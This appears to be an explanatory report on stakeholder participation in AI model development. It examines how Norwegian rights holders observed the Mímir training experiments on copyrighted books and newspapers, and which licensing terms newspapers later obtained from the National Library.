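# Letting affected groups observe AI model development before they negotiate terms of use

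## What does it mean to observe model development before negotiating over its use?

In observation before negotiation, a developer trains experimental artificial intelligence models while the groups they affect follow the work. The two sides negotiate the deployment terms only after this observation, which cover payment, permitted uses, withdrawal and monitoring after release. The model is usually a language model, which learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a very large body of writing. Its affected stakeholders are the people or groups whose data, work, income or treatment depends on it, whether or not they use it.

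In Norway's Mímir project of 2024, the National Library and two university research groups trained 17 language models to find out what copyrighted books and newspapers add to a model. Organisations of rights holders (authors, publishers and others who own copyright) followed the work in meetings. The library's AI adviser, Svein Arne Brygfjeld, wrote in *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* that the organisations could "monitor and to some extent influence the process". Negotiations over payment and a licence came afterwards.

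Anyone who cannot observe a model's development depends on what the developer publishes, which is often thin. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for describing a model's training. For 27 of the releases, the developer had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but little of the material behind them. These releases met about five criteria on average. Twenty-three of them gave the size of the training data, but none gave an adequate breakdown by subject domain, so a publisher could learn how much text was used but not how much of it was news. The criteria are strict, and partial answers received no credit. Still, in 24 comparisons between a release and its predecessor in the same model family, the score fell in 11 and rose in six.

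### From data to licence

Development begins with choosing which data sources to include, how to filter them and how often to repeat each one. The natural record of these choices is a list of sources with word counts. The model card for NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, a test model from the Norwegian library's AI laboratory, has two such lists. Newspapers supply about 3.5 billion of the 35.9 billion words collected, but 6.4 billion of the 47.6 billion words in the final mixture. Their share rose from about 10 to 13 per cent because the laboratory counted everything in Nynorsk, the less common of the two written forms of Norwegian, ten times. A publisher bargaining over payment by volume would want to know which figure applied. The European Union's template for public summaries of training content is simpler, and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is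 a completed example. Before training starts, the developer can remove a source by deleting files and rebuilding the collection, but afterwards the dependable remedy is to train again without it.

In pre-training, the model learns general language skills from the collected text. The developer chooses the model's size and design and how long to train it. An observer could see the training settings and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves during training. These records can also be made public. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, released checkpoints from every major stage, along with data mixtures, code and evaluation protocols.

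Pre-training also accounts for most of the cost. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that one model took roughly 250,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Pre-training took 235,000 of these, and the later fine-tuning and alignment took about 4,000. At the paper's assumed price of €2 an hour, repeating pre-training would cost about €470,000, and repeating the later work about €8,000. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the main run alone took around 6 million GPU-hours for the largest version of Apertus, a Swiss public model. Developers do sometimes start over. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company restarted one run after a trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But an outsider's objection would have to be serious to make a developer do the same.

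Before they commit that much, developers test their choices by comparing training runs that differ in a single factor. To measure what newspapers add, a developer trains two models of the same design, one with the newspapers and one without, and gives both the same tests. If the model with newspapers is also trained on more text in total, its better score may come as much from the extra text as from the journalism. Intuition is a poor substitute for these experiments. For example, Hugging Face notes that scientific papers, though clearly high-quality text, can make small models worse because their style is so narrow.

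The record at this stage consists of the plan of runs and, later, the results. Finished runs stay valid, but each additional run needs more computing time. The 17 Mímir models took 270,000 GPU-hours, according to the National Library of Norway's *The Mimir Project Technical Report* (2025). An observer who wants a different comparison should therefore ask for it while the plan is still a draft.

A developer can avoid much of this expense with a warm start, in which training begins from an existing model instead of from random values, but observers can then learn less about the training data. The laboratory's test model starts from Google's Gemma 4, so the Norwegians can document the text they added but not the text Google used. The three Gemma releases that Islam and Zaman examined met only five, five and four of the 24 criteria.

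Evaluation determines what counts as a good model. The developer chooses the tests and how to score them, and an observer could see the questions, the raw scores and samples of output. When the National Library of Norway (2026) announced its Borealis models in May, it reported each model's best score across prompts with zero to five worked examples, a convention that can raise a score but never lower it. Even complete records may be useless to observers who can't interpret them. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, note that an ordinary user can do nothing with an F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, until somebody explains it. A developer that has kept its checkpoints can easily run new tests on them later, but a headline score is harder to withdraw once both sides have used it in a negotiation.

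Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and shapes its conduct, including what it refuses to do. The records from this stage are the example tasks and any written guidance the developer uses. Changes are relatively quick to make here. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about nine days of post-training against 47 of pre-training, and its developers routinely ran each post-training stage several times. The Borealis models come in "full" and "open" versions whose training data differ only in about 10,000 tasks, such as writing headlines, that the library made from licensed newspapers. The pair therefore also serves as a comparison run, in which the full versions did slightly better on some measures. Anyone who objects to the newspaper material can use a model trained without it. Offering that choice would have taken far more computing if the material had gone into pre-training.

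The release licence comes last and governs who may use the model and for what. Developers should show observers a draft, because redrafting takes lawyers' time but no computing. Once the developer has published the weights, a stricter licence on the next version does not retrieve the copies people already hold. The National Library of Norway (2026) explains that the newspaper publishers' agreement with the Norwegian state also covered the licence. For instance, users may not build services whose main purpose is to replace access to the licensed press.

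On cost alone, observers do best to arrive before data collection closes and return when the licence is negotiated. Jauhar and colleagues discuss a similar "hourglass" pattern, taken from the political scientist Jon Elster's work on constitution-making, in which many people participate at the start and the end while a closed group deliberates in between. They warn against pressing the analogy. Observing training experiments opens the middle stage to observers, though without giving them a say in it. There is some reason to keep that stage closed, since people with detailed knowledge of a system can misuse it, so Jauhar and colleagues want organisers to vet participants and decide what information to share.

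### The experiment and the released model

An affected group might observe a training experiment, which a developer runs to learn something, such as what a particular kind of data contributes. It might instead observe the development of the model that people will use. Deployment terms apply to the model in use, and an experiment provides only indirect evidence about that model.

In Norway, the models that rights holders observed in 2024 were very different from those later released. The Mímir models they observed had 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and followed a design by the French company Mistral. The later Borealis models came in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and were warm-started from Gemma 3. In May 2026, the only licensed newspaper material in Borealis was the set of 10,000 tasks. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind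 it* (2026) reports that newspaper text had also been added to pre-training by the August launch.

That limits the evidence but doesn't necessarily make it useless. Hugging Face cautions that promising results from small runs sometimes don't hold at full scale. A warm start adds another doubt, because text that helps a model trained from scratch may help less, or differently, when the starting model has already been trained on much of the web. An experiment can inform negotiations over the value of a kind of data, but a novelist who wants to know whether the released model reproduces passages from their novel needs access to the later development or a right to test the product.

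### Five roles at one meeting

A stakeholder invited to take part may be informed, observe, be consulted, vote, or hold a veto, in increasing order of strength. Suppose, for example, that a public laboratory is building a model for a small language. It meets to decide whether to keep a regional newspaper's court reports, which name private people, in the training data. In a comparison run, the model scored two points lower on a test of legal reading when trained without the reports. The journalists' union wants them removed.

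If the union has only a right to information, the laboratory writes to it in April to say that the reports will stay in. If the union is an observer, its delegate attends the meeting in March, sees the two-point figure, and hears an engineer doubt that it means much. The delegate has no right to a reply, and the reports stay in, but the union now knows that the laboratory could do without them. With a right to consultation, the union files a written objection and the laboratory must answer with reasons. The laboratory might keep the reports but remove the names. If the union has one of five votes, its delegate needs two allies but finds only one, so the reports stay in. With a veto, the reports come out unless the union agrees to keep them, so the laboratory has to start the meeting by asking what the union would accept.

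Here, an observer role gives a stakeholder the right to see plans, methods or results during development, but no vote. An influence role lets the stakeholder change a decision through advice that the developer must answer, a vote or a veto. Consultation that the developer may ignore without responding counts as observation, whatever its organisers call it.

The scale ranks formal rights, but a group's actual influence can be greater or smaller than its rank suggests. In the letter that set up Mímir, reproduced in NTNU's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content* (2024), the ministry invited the organisations only "to follow the project", yet by Brygfjeld's account they had some influence on it. Researchers sometimes change a plan because an observer asks an awkward question, while a single vote on a large committee may achieve less.

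Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation (1969) ranks public processes by how much power they give citizens. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) adapts it to AI with three rungs. People must first have enough information and understanding to decide whether to take part, then be free to agree or refuse, and finally have agency, the capacity to shape the outcome. Each rung requires the ones below it. Observing before negotiating fits the first two rungs well, since observation gives people information and negotiation gives them a chance to refuse. Whether they also gain agency depends on what happens if they refuse.

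### What each side can do without an agreement

Negotiation theorists call this the outside option, meaning what a party gets if there is no deal. Suppose in the same invented case that the newspaper's whole archive is up for licensing, and that the finished model would be worth €10 million to the laboratory with the archive and €9 million without it. The laboratory will then pay at most €1 million. If the newspaper expects to lose €300,000 in subscriptions, any fee between €300,000 and €1 million leaves both better off. If the model were instead worth €9.9 million without the archive, the laboratory would pay at most €100,000, which would not cover the newspaper's loss, so there would be no deal.

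Roughly speaking, a comparison run measures the developer's outside option. Converting test scores into euros takes a good deal of judgement, but the run gives both sides a common starting point. It can also weaken the observers' position by showing that the developer barely needs them. In Norway the result favoured the observers. The *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026), to which the licensing organisation Kopinor is a party, refers to the "substantial value" that Mímir had established.

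Data owners already have a property right when they negotiate. Copyright lets them refuse, and Brygfjeld concedes that in most cases developers cannot train on recent Norwegian books and newspapers without infringing it. However, under the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, rights holders can opt their works out of text and data mining unless the mining is for scientific research, so the same publisher may have less bargaining power over an experiment than over a commercial product.

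Workers seldom own the data that their work produces, but where the law protects these rights, they can bargain collectively and strike. Ajmani and colleagues open their study with examples that include the Hollywood writers' strike, which was in part over the threat of AI to writers' jobs. A strike is a strong outside option as long as the employer needs the labour. If the AI system is meant to replace that labour, the option loses value as the system improves. Timing therefore matters more to a union than to a publisher, whose copyright is no weaker after the model works.

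Communities, such as the speakers of a minority language or the residents of a district where the police use face recognition, can often only protest, petition or go to the press. Some have more leverage. Volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit, for example, closed more than 8,000 of its forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. But most affected people have no contract with the developer and no service to withdraw. The law could give them more leverage, as it has in other fields. Jauhar and colleagues point to India's land acquisition act, which requires the consent of 80 per cent of affected families for certain purchases on behalf of private companies, and to the Nagoya Protocol, an international treaty on genetic resources under which communities must give informed consent before others use their traditional knowledge.

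### Better oversight or co-optation

Observers of the same meetings can reach opposite conclusions about their purpose. One view is that the meetings improve oversight, because affected groups learn what the model is made of while it is still practical to change it, and can then negotiate over measured effects instead of rumours. On this view the developer benefits too, because the people a system affects know things about its failings that engineers do not. Jauhar and colleagues make both claims about participation in general, and add that people adopt a system more readily when they have had a part in developing it.

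The other account is co-optation, in which the developer brings its critics into a process that lowers their opposition but gives them no power over the outcome. Jauhar and colleagues list this as a risk of participation and trace it to two motives, commercial gain and the wish to look legitimate. Ajmani and colleagues use the harsher phrase "participation washing" and cite a review of participatory AI projects in which many researchers had tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. An observer who has attended every meeting may find it awkward to denounce the result, and the developer can truthfully say that its critics were present.

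The dispute is partly about the meaning of "legitimacy", which can refer to whether a decision is rightful or whether people believe it is. Those who think observation improves oversight expect it to make decisions both more rightful and more widely seen as rightful, because informed parties will agree to fairer terms. Others see observation as co-optation and expect it to strengthen people's belief that the decision is rightful, while the terms stay much as the developer would have written them alone.

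## What did Norwegian rights holders see and influence in the Mímir training experiments?

No published account of Mímir describes a model, set of texts or test that changed because of what the rights holders' organisations said at the meetings. Their only documented effect came after the results were in, when some newspapers stopped the release of part of the work, which their existing agreements with the National Library allowed them to do.

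### From a demand for payment to an invitation

Norway's writers had asked for information as well as money before the Mímir project existed. In August 2023 their organisations made four joint demands to two ministries, according to Den norske Forfatterforening's *Årsmøtet 2024* (2024), the annual-meeting papers of the Norwegian union of fiction writers. They wanted copyright written into the national digital strategy, an updated law, a compensation scheme for the use of their works, and an exchange of knowledge with the authorities. A month later the newspaper *VG* found Norwegian books in Books3, a collection that AI developers had used for training without permission. The union checked the collection and found works by 32 of its roughly 750 members.

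The demand that led to Mímir came in November 2023, when rights holders contacted the government and demanded compensation for the use of their material in training generative AI, according to the National Library of Norway's technical report on the experiments, *The Mímir Project* (2024). *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), the conference paper that followed, describes these rights holders as organisations representing publishing houses.

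In its letter to the library on 8 December, the ministry cited questions the library itself had raised about training Norwegian models on copyrighted text, and did not mention this demand. It asked the library to investigate, if possible, what such text was worth in training, and only then to consider, based on the results, whether there were grounds for a compensation scheme. The research partners therefore kept the scheme outside the project. The experiments could measure how much a kind of text improved a model, but the parties left payment for later.

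The partners also decided early who would make the choices that mattered most to the observers. At a meeting on 5 January 2024, the library's director and professors from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) agreed to finish by the summer. The library would build one collection of text with copyrighted content and one without, and the two university groups would decide which models to train and how to test them. NTNU does not list anyone from the authors' or publishers' organisations as attending.

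### Seventeen models in six months

The library could start quickly because it already had most of the text. Norwegian law requires publishers to deposit copies of what they publish, and the library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 per cent of the country's newspapers. The researchers built two collections from this and other sources. The "base" collection had 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code, and out-of-copyright books and newspapers. The "extended" collection added the books and newspapers that publishers still control, for a total of 82 billion words.

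The division between the two datasets was less clean than the labels "without copyright" and "with copyright" suggest. Base contained some newspapers whose publishers had let the library use their text for language technology, and much of the text on the web is copyrighted too. Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024), the Norwegian version of the technical report, describes base only as "mainly" free of copyrighted content. The later conference paper calls the added material "publisher-controlled", which is more accurate.

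About 26 billion of the extra 42 billion words came from books and newspapers. De la Rosa and colleagues say they also added more foreign-language text to the extended collection, to keep the same balance between Norwegian and other languages. That presumably accounts for most of the other 16 billion.

The researchers began with four core models. They trained two from scratch, one on the base collection and one on the extended collection, and trained another two on the same collections starting from Mistral 7B. All four had the same amount of training, so the base models went over their smaller collection more often. A better score for an extended model therefore could not come from longer training, but it could still come from more varied text, regardless of who owned it.

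Next, the researchers further trained the base model they had built from scratch, separately on each of nine subsets of the restricted material. These included newspapers, fiction, non-fiction, translated books, books originally written in Norwegian, and some combinations of these. Many of the books had no genre label, so the researchers built a classifier that sorted them into fiction and non-fiction with 98 per cent accuracy. Finally, they trained each of the four core models on about 5,000 example instructions written by research assistants, bringing the total to 17 models.

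Teams at different institutions ran the experiments on three kinds of hardware, which could have distorted the comparisons. To check for this, each team trained a small control model on the same text, and the results nearly matched.

The researchers compared the finished models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills such as translation, summarising, reading comprehension and world knowledge. Few Norwegian tests existed when the project began, so they had to write new ones during the same six months. They kept each model's best score, as the library later did with Borealis. The overall figure adds up scores of quite different kinds, which the researchers acknowledge is a problem.

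### Newspapers helped and novels did not

Average scores rose with most of the restricted material. The figures below are changes relative to the base model trained from scratch.

| Restricted text in training | Billions of words | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (the extended model) | 26.1 | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
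| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |

A newspaper publisher could hardly have asked for a better result. Newspapers made up about a third of the restricted words, yet on their own they produced almost the whole gain. The position of non-fiction depends on what one compares it with. Non-fiction books improved the base model by 3.22 per cent, but a model trained on both non-fiction and newspapers did only 0.15 points better than one trained on newspapers alone. A developer who already had the newspapers could cite the second figure, and a publisher of textbooks would prefer the first. (Every slice had the same number of training steps, so in the combined run the books also took the place of some newspaper text.)

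A missing control run affects every row except the top one. The researchers compared the nine further-trained models with a base model that had 10,000 fewer training steps, and none of the 17 models was a base model trained for 10,000 more steps on its own text. Nobody can tell how much of the 6.37 per cent, if any, comes from the extra training. Comparisons between slices are safer because all nine models had the same extra steps. The control run would have needed little compute, since each of the nine used between 4,800 and 9,100 GPU-hours, or about 2 to 3 per cent of the project's total.

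The slices also differed in size. To give each the same amount of training, the researchers repeated the small ones, so training went through the fiction more than five times but the newspapers only about twice. A fifth pass usually improves a model less than the first. The National Library of Norway concedes that the pattern might look different with less repetition. It describes an alternative in which the researchers would remove one slice at a time from the extended collection and train a new model from scratch on the rest. That would come closer to measuring how much worse the model becomes if one group refuses, which is what a negotiator wants to know. However, comparing the two methods would have taken about five times the computing power.

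Each slice result also comes from a single run. The researchers do not report testing whether the differences between slices could be due to chance, so a fall of 1.4 per cent is weak evidence that fiction harms a model. A gain of more than 6 per cent is more reliable, and it recurs in several of the runs that included newspapers.

### The effect shrank with a warm start

The warm-start result was the most awkward for the bargaining that followed. Among the models trained from scratch, the extended model ranked above the base model in all nine skills. Among the warm-started models, which began from Mistral, the extended model ranked higher in four skills, lower in three and tied in two. The library describes this difference as very small and says it needs further testing for statistical significance. Warm-started models were also the best overall, so a developer who wanted a good Norwegian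 model in 2024 had reason to use a warm start.

The researchers made a small error in reporting this. Their text says the extended warm-started model led in fairness and truthfulness and the base one led in Norwegian language, but their ranking shows the reverse. The same mismatch appears in the English report, the Norwegian version and the conference paper, which suggests that few outsiders checked the text against the numbers.

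De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller effect. One is that quantity matters more than quality. A warm-started model has already been trained on a lot of text, and at some point more text of any kind improves it little. The other is that Mistral's training data, which the company has not disclosed, may already have included similar text.

These explanations have different implications for rights holders. If quantity explains the small effect, developers who start from an existing model have less need of Norwegian books and newspapers. If the starting model had already learned from such text, the effect is weak evidence of what the text is worth, and somebody may have used it without paying. The Books3 discovery had shown that Norwegian books circulated in training data, but not that Mistral had used them. The experiments could not show which explanation was right,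 and the researchers call it a "notable flaw" of the design that they did not use a starting model with traceable training data, such as the American OLMo.

Observers who relied on the technical report would also have missed a finding about instruction training that appears in the conference paper. In the report, the library stressed that training on instructions improved all four core models and concluded that the main advantage lay in the pre-training data. In the paper, the researchers add that this training seemed to narrow the gap between base and extended, and they suggest that copyrighted books and newspapers might matter less as developers collect larger sets of instructions. This favours the developer, though it is tentative because the researchers used only 5,000 instructions.

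### What happened at the meetings

The observers' own account of their part is a single sentence in *Årsmøtet 2025* (2025), the papers for the March 2025 annual meeting of the fiction writers' union, Den norske Forfatterforening. The union told its members that it and the other writers' organisations had followed Mímir through several meetings. Brygfjeld, the library's adviser, wrote the same month that rights holders from the newspaper and literary sectors had been able to follow the project closely. Including the newspapers apparently went beyond the ministry's letter, since the Norwegian word it used for publishers, *forleggere*, normally means book publishers.

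According to both accounts, the meetings took place, but neither gives dates, agendas or attendees' names. Neither version of the technical report mentions the meetings. Based on the published record, the observers may have seen the list of planned runs before training began, the raw scores as they arrived, or only a set of slides in June.

The same goes for the influence that Brygfjeld mentions, of which he gives no examples. One possible example is the decision to test translated books separately from books originally written in Norwegian, which clearly matters to translators and authors. But the researchers present the data slices simply as a way to compare kinds of text, and they credit nobody outside the project with the idea. On this evidence, the organisations observed the experiments, and any influence they had on them is undocumented.

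Brygfjeld describes the meetings as an important way to prepare for later negotiations. In the autumn of 2024 the library and the rights holders' organisations used the results to draw up shared principles for a possible agreement. The library's *NB Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes Mímir as the basis for continuing work on a compensation scheme. The observers therefore had good reason to treat the results as evidence in a coming negotiation, even though the partners had kept the scheme out of the experiments.

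Rights holders also had sources of knowledge outside the meetings. The licensing organisation Kopinor ran its own project on AI and copyright in 2024 and produced three briefing notes. The press ran another in parallel, with a steering group from the media companies' association MBL, the trade press, the editors' association and the journalists' union. Some of this knowledge still came from the developer's side, because Brygfjeld wrote the part on training data in the press project's report, MBL's *GKI, opphavsretten og de redaktørstyrte mediene* (2024). Few people in Norway knew more about the subject, but publishers who wanted a second opinion on the library's approach would not have found one there.

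The writers mostly sought legal help. Den norske Forfatterforening engaged a lawyer in early 2023 and later joined the other writers' organisations in commissioning a legal study of ways to pay authors. This was sensible preparation for a dispute about rights, but less useful for judging an experiment. A lawyer probably would not have noticed the missing control run, which a statistician might have caught.

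### Consent and its limits

De la Rosa and colleagues write that they used the deposited books and newspapers with the consent of the Norwegian rights holders, and they thank the organisations' representatives for agreeing. Later in the same paper, however, they write that content creators "have not consented to the use of their work". Both statements can be true if the organisations agreed and nobody asked the individual authors.

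The union's papers are consistent with this. In March 2025, the board asked members for the first time to let Kopinor license their works for AI. It considered AI training a new kind of use that had not existed when the union wrote its statutes, and thought the annual meeting should decide. The vote concerned licences, not research, but it suggests that the union had no specific mandate from its members on AI training during the experiments.

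Authors were meanwhile trying to prevent such training elsewhere. In February 2024, with the Mímir project under way, three organisations of fiction writers and the publishers' association agreed to add a clause to the standard book contract that forbids publishers to train AI on an author's work or let anyone else do so. The clause was meant to protect authors until the parties agreed on a system for collective licensing. It binds only publishers, so it did not cover the library, which had its copies through legal deposit.

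The library may not have needed anyone's consent for the experiments. In a memo that Den norske Forfatterforening attached to its 2025 papers, Kopinor explains that a regulation already allowed the library to copy works in its collections to build language collections for research. It adds that the library relied on this rule, among others, for its research on AI models. If the organisations had refused, the library might therefore have lost their goodwill and found it harder to get a licence later, but the training might still have gone ahead.

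The writers knew how easily the library could share their work. In its 2024 papers, the union recalled the library saying at a recent conference that it need only "press a button" to share its digitised material. The union told members that it was watching this point particularly closely. It also wrote that it had strong faith in a specifically Norwegian solution that would benefit authors, which may help explain why its representatives cooperated.

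### How the newspapers stopped a release

Some newspapers had firmer rights than the authors did. Over the years, the National Library of Norway had made agreements with them to use their text for language technology. According to the library, the structure of the language (the words and how they fit together) generally mattered more in these agreements than the intellectual content. On that understanding, the researchers had put the newspapers into the base collection and planned to release both the collection and the models trained on it.

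Then the researchers told their partners the results. Some rights holders responded by demanding a new interpretation of the agreements, in light of the findings and of generative AI in general. The researchers could no longer release the exact models they had trained. They removed the affected newspapers, about a billion words, and trained two replacements, one from scratch and one with a warm start from Mistral. They released these under a permissive licence. (They had never intended to publish the models trained on the restricted books and newspapers.)

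This is the clearest case in Mímir of rights holders changing what the developer did. They did so after the experiments, using agreements that in practice let them veto the release. Learning the results evidently mattered too, because the newspapers had accepted the agreements for years and made their demand once they knew how much newspaper text could improve a language model. A writer with the same information but no such agreement could not have held up the release in the same way.

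The follow-up was less helpful to the rights holders, because the replacement models performed about as well as the originals without this particular billion words. That doesn't contradict the 6.37 per cent gain, which came from nine times as much newspaper text, but it shows that a developer may need a whole category of text without needing any one supplier of it.

### Fiction and the choice of tests

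Newspaper publishers gained most from the choice of tests. Reading comprehension, summarising and knowledge of the world are close to what journalists do, and the knowledge tests included quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK. Kopinor told its member organisations in a memo that the project had pointed to non-fiction and media content in particular. The newspapers also reached an agreement first. They secured NOK 45 million at the end of 2025, while talks on books were still open early the next year, according to Den norske Forfatterforening's *Forfatterforeningens årsmelding 2025–2026* (2026). The test results are only one possible reason the newspapers reached an agreement before the book sector.

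Fiction fared much worse. The model trained further on fiction produced the most varied text but did worst in grammar and punctuation. The researchers called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate, whose novels can run for hundreds of pages with hardly a full stop. The tests of Norwegian included a comma benchmark and a task that involved correcting grammatical errors. After training on five billion words of fiction several times over, the model may well have picked up habits that such tests penalise but a reader of novels would not mind.

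Only one of the nine skills, variation and readability, came close to measuring style. It was based on repetition, sentence length and the share of long words. None tested whether a model could tell a story, follow a plot or write convincing dialogue. In the technical report, the library admits that it lacked proper ways to assess creative ability and warns of a possible bias towards "more commercially valuable and automation-prone tasks". It would be fairer to say that fiction did not help the model with the office work the researchers tested.

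That qualification became less prominent in later accounts of the findings. In the Norwegian version of August 2024, Nasjonalbiblioteket concluded that the benefit of copyrighted material came largely from factual content and "to a lesser extent" from fiction, which sounds like a small benefit. In the abstract of the conference paper, the researchers wrote that adding fiction "seems to be detrimental". Both statements were based on the same figure of 1.4 per cent. The researchers called for new tests of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language only in the paper's suggestions for future work.

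The fiction writers' union attended meetings, so its representatives could presumably have contested the tests. But the university groups had the power to choose the tests, and they were writing some of them under a deadline that, according to the library, influenced every decision. No account records an objection or shows whether the observers saw the tests before the researchers used them.

In the 2025 papers, the union's board told members that copyrighted content gives Norwegian language models high quality, but it did not mention that the members' own kind of writing had lowered the average score. The board may not have taken in the result, or may have thought it too weak to repeat. It may also have had a tactical reason to leave it out. The board argued that negotiating together through Kopinor gives strength, and an organisation that bargains alongside non-fiction writers has little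 to gain from separate figures for novels.

The board also assured members that the mandate to Kopinor did not prevent the union from seeking compensation on cultural policy grounds, like the compensation Norwegian authors already receive for library lending. Under such a scheme, the state could pay novelists because AI threatens their market, whether or not the tests showed that their novels improve a model.

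A better test of fiction would have required human readers, and the researchers recognised that judging creative work often does. The union, Den norske Forfatterforening, has a literary council that reads all the fiction published in Norway to recommend writers for state grants, and the union says this makes the council uniquely competent to judge quality. No account of the project mentions anyone asking the council to read what the models wrote.

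## What terms did the Norwegian rights holders obtain afterwards?

Norwegian newspapers and their journalists obtained NOK 45 million a year, limits on which articles the National Library may use, and a ban on services that replace their own. Authors and book publishers also negotiated terms, but the government's 2027 budget proposal contained no money to pay them. None of the rights holders gained a share in the models or a vote on how the library trains them.

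### Two sets of talks

The bargaining began with principles that the library and the organisations drew up in autumn 2024, based on Mímir's results. Neither the final newspaper agreement nor Kopinor's account of the talks describes these principles, so it is hard to tell which later terms came from them.

In 2025 both sides obtained the authority to negotiate. The National Library of Norway's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) reports that the government told the library to try to reach agreements with rights holders so that it could publish models lawfully. Kopinor needed permission from its 23 member organisations, which represent authors, journalists, publishers and other rights holders. Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* reports that they gave permission during the year, both for training and for the text that people feed into a finished model.

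The talks for newspapers and books then ran separately. MBL, the media companies' association, negotiated and administers the newspaper agreement, although Kopinor signed it. Separate talks let the newspapers, the group with the best results from Mímir, settle first and alone. That weakened the fiction writers' board's argument to its members that negotiating together gives strength.

### What the newspapers licensed

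The library's acting director and Kopinor's chief executive signed the newspaper agreement on 19 December 2025. It covers only text and excludes magazines, weeklies and the trade press. The library chooses which newspapers to use in each model. It may train general-purpose models and share them free of charge, but it may not train specialised models for delivering news or give the collected text to anyone else. A company that wants the text must get permission from the rights holders, and the library will then help deliver it. Publishers can therefore still sell the same articles to other developers.

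The limit on recent articles is oddly worded. In Kopinor's English version, the agreement applies to publications "published in Norway up to one year from the date of publication", and the Norwegian original, Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), is no clearer. Read literally, the phrase could mean that the library may use an article only during its first year, which would leave recent news unprotected.

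Both sides evidently mean the opposite, but they may differ on the exact cutoff. On its licensing page, the National Library of Norway counts the year back from the model's publication, so the cutoff moves forward with each release. On that reading, a model published in August 2026 could include articles up to August 2025. But Greger (2026), in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*, reported for the journalists' magazine *Journalisten* that Pernille Børset, the head of MBL's legal department, described a limit at the end of 2024. So far the difference hasn't mattered, because the library has used the earlier date. The model card for one of the May models, NbAiLab's *borealis-1b*, gives a cutoff of 1 January 2025, and the August preview has the same one. The difference could matter later, since the newest articles are the most valuable.

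The agreement also does not cover any training a base model had before the library began work on it (clause 11), although the parties complain in the preamble that global technology companies have built generative AI largely on unlawful use of copyrighted works. The publishers thus licensed their text for further training of Google's Gemma 4, a model whose original training data they cannot inspect.

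The parties relied on an extended collective licence to cover newspapers and journalists who are not members of Kopinor. A representative organisation negotiates such a licence, which by law also covers rights holders who are not its members. The licence requires approval from the Norwegian Industrial Property Office, and under the agreement the library may use non-members' work only with that approval. If the licence turns out not to cover AI training, the library and Kopinor will split the cost of non-members' claims equally.

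### What NOK 45 million buys

The payment is fixed at a total of NOK 45 million for 2026 and rises with consumer prices from 2027. It does not depend on how many words the library uses, how many models it trains or how many people use them. The library gives its models away, so it has no licence income to share. The developers of a Dutch model, by contrast, promised their data suppliers a share of revenue.

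Spread over the 9.0 billion words of newspaper material in Mímir, NOK 45 million a year is roughly NOK 5 per 1,000 words, though the licensed collection may differ in size. The August preview used 3.54 billion words of newspaper text before any repetition, by NbAiLab's count, which would raise the rate to about NOK 12.70 per 1,000. At these rates, a 600-word article would earn between about NOK 3 and NOK 8 a year, before the newspaper and its journalists divide the money. The parties agreed on neither rate, and the library could use far more text next year for the same payment.

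The total could not have come from Mímir's results either, because a 6 per cent gain on a set of language tests cannot be converted into kroner. Børset told Greger that it had been hard to find a clear level of payment because nobody had done this before, and that the publishers would spend time assessing whether the payment was right. The agreed sum equals the government's appropriation. The government had presented the project in its budget before the parties signed, but it is unclear whether the negotiators proposed the amount or fitted their agreement to it.

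### Ways out

A rights holder can withdraw works at any time, but only from future training. If a local newspaper withdraws in October 2026, the library must leave its articles out of later training runs, but the models from August stay in circulation unchanged.

Each quarter, rights holders list individual articles they want removed, for reasons such as privacy, defamation or copyright infringement. The library deletes these articles from the collection and keeps a record that the rights holders can inspect. People named in the articles have no such right under the agreement and would have to persuade the newspaper or rely on data protection law. Freelance journalists may be in a similar position, because although the withdrawal clause refers to all "affected rightsholders", the clause on the agreement's scope mentions only exclusions that MBL's members have found justified.

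The library protected itself against a mass withdrawal by accepting the deal on the assumption that the remaining text would be representative in volume, language, genre and period. If a material assumption fails, either party may demand new terms, including a new price, or terminate the agreement immediately. Large owners therefore have more influence over the agreement than a local editor, because the departure of a large newspaper group might undermine that assumption, while the loss of one small newspaper would hardly affect it.

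Otherwise, either side can first leave at the end of 2027, if it gives notice by the end of September that year. By then the newspapers should have received two payments, a little over NOK 90 million in total. Termination does not affect models that the library has already trained and shared, so in 2028 the publishers can withhold only permission for further training. The value of that permission depends on how quickly the old models become outdated. A model trained on no newspapers since 2024 will soon be poor at current affairs, but it may write good Norwegian for years.

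### What the publishers can still see

While the agreement is in force, the parties must meet regularly to discuss how it is working and whether advances in AI call for changes. The clause requiring this is headed "Supervisory body", but nobody votes at the meetings. The publishers' influence comes from other clauses, mainly the rights to withdraw works and to terminate the agreement.

The publishers also have no express right to follow the training. The library must tell Kopinor what the dataset contains, but only to help Kopinor divide the money. The agreement does not mention training plans, comparison runs or test results. The newspapers had been invited to follow Mímir, but they obtained no equivalent invitation for the models that people actually use. The library could still choose to offer one at the contact meetings.

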